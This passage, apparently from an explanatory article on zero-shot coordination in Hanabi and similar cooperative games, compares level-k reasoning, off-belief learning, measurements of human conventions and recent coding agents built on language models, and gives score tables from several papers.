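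Level-k reasoning seems well suited to this problem. If everyone starts from the same level-0 policy and computes best responses, everyone should reach the same result. But *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reported that it didn't produce high cross-play scores in Hanabi. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, found out why. They started from a player who chooses at random among the legal moves, and compared training one level at a time with training all levels at once:

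| Level-5 agent paired with | One level at a time | All levels at once |
|---|---|---|
| the level-4 agent from its own run | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| a level-4 agent from another run | 17.0 | 23.2 |

An agent trained against a finished partner learns that partner's accidental habits, and the agent at the next level builds on them. If all levels train together instead, each partner keeps changing, so an agent can't rely on any one version's habits. The agents therefore needed both a shared starting point and a training method that kept small random differences from growing into conventions.

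### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example to show another weakness of level-k in longer games. Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob can't. She can switch on a lamp without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or leave the game with 1 point. If she stays, Bob can either leave with 0.5 points or guess the pet, scoring 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong.

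A level-1 Alice assumes that Bob chooses at random. Removing the barrier would then earn her −4.8 on average and using the lamp would earn her 0.2, so she leaves. Agents that train with copies of themselves learn to use the lamp as a code, but it means "cat" for half of them and "dog" for the other half, so they score 10 or −10 in cross-play. Removing the barrier instead would earn 5 with any sensible partner.

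Off-belief learning finds that solution by separating the past from the future. The agent interprets everything that has already happened as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$ had chosen it, but plans as if everyone will follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. Let $Q(a \mid h)$ be the expected score from taking action $a$ after history $h$ under those two assumptions. The new policy is a soft response:

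$$\pi_1(a \mid h) \propto \exp\bigl(Q(a \mid h)/T\bigr)$$

The number $1/T$ acts as a rationality parameter. If $\pi_0$ is random, Bob learns nothing from the lamp, but he still believes what he sees once the barrier is gone, and Alice can rely on this.

Hu and colleagues prove that each $\pi_0$ leads to exactly one $\pi_1$ for any $T$ above zero. On the last turn, $\pi_0$ fixes the player's beliefs and there is no future to plan for, so the soft response is unique. Given $\pi_0$, the response on each earlier turn depends only on the responses after it, so it is unique too. The argument requires players to take turns. Every $\pi_0$ that ignores private information leads to the same $\pi_1$, so the exact starting policy matters less.

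Repeating the procedure, with each level's policy as the next level's $\pi_0$, brings conventions back gradually. These are the average scores in two-player Hanabi:

| Level | Cross-play | With a bot that prefers colour hints | With a bot that prefers number hints | With a bot that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 13.2 | 10.8 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 23.2 | 18.7 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 23.7 | 20.7 | 15.6 | 16.5 |
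| 4 | 23.8 | 21.8 | 14.5 | 16.8 |

An agent that assumes no conventions can therefore score nearly 21. After level 2, further reasoning raises the score with the colour bot and lowers it with the number bot, so the agents are moving towards one particular set of conventions. The uniqueness theorem applies only to exact calculation. In the game with the pet, separate runs diverged at higher levels, because some situations were so rare that the agents learned little about them, and each level amplified the noise. This is the problem of unexpected messages again, caused here by limited data.

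### Conventions that people already share

Human partners don't start from random play. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measured how much Hanabi players rely on conventions. They calculated how often each play would fail if the player knew only the literal content of the hints, and subtracted the actual failure rate. The difference was 1.6 percentage points for level-1 off-belief agents, 21.7 for level 5 and 26.2 for people from an online community that teaches its own conventions.

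In the situations where both groups use conventions, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2, so their advantage doesn't show that they reason more deeply than level 5. Much of their remaining advantage came from hints that point to a card other than the ones they touch. After a colour hint of this kind, the difference was 61 points for people and 14 for level-5 agents. These plays are rare, but they show that a community can teach a convention that several rounds of reasoning from random play don't produce.

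Agents therefore need some source of human conventions. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained test partners on more than 100,000 human games. In two-player games with these partners, an agent trained with off-belief learning scored 21.0. The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.4, or 9.9 when its instructions described the conventions.

Language models have improved enormously since then. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave models two hours to write a Hanabi policy as a computer program and test it against copies of itself. In some runs, the model also received a written description of the community's basic conventions. The table gives average scores, including those with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows these conventions:

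| Agent | Cross-play | Human-trained partners | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with the conventions | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

With Will-Hanabi, the written conventions work like a shared lexicon. They slightly lowered Fable's score with the human-trained partners, perhaps because those partners learned from people who combine and adapt many conventions. The hybrid is a neural network that trains with copies of itself and is penalized when its choices differ from the program's. Like ReCo, it uses conventions as a default and tries to stay close to them. It scored highest with both kinds of partner.

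Coding agents also had the best cross-play scores in every tested version of two other cooperative games, Overcooked V2 and Yokai, where they received no conventions. Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge the models share from training may help. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard Overcooked V2 layouts, so it had probably not memorized solutions to them. But models trained on much of the same human writing could still have similar expectations about what a sensible partner would do. Chirra and colleagues did not measure how much the agents' success depends on this common starting point.
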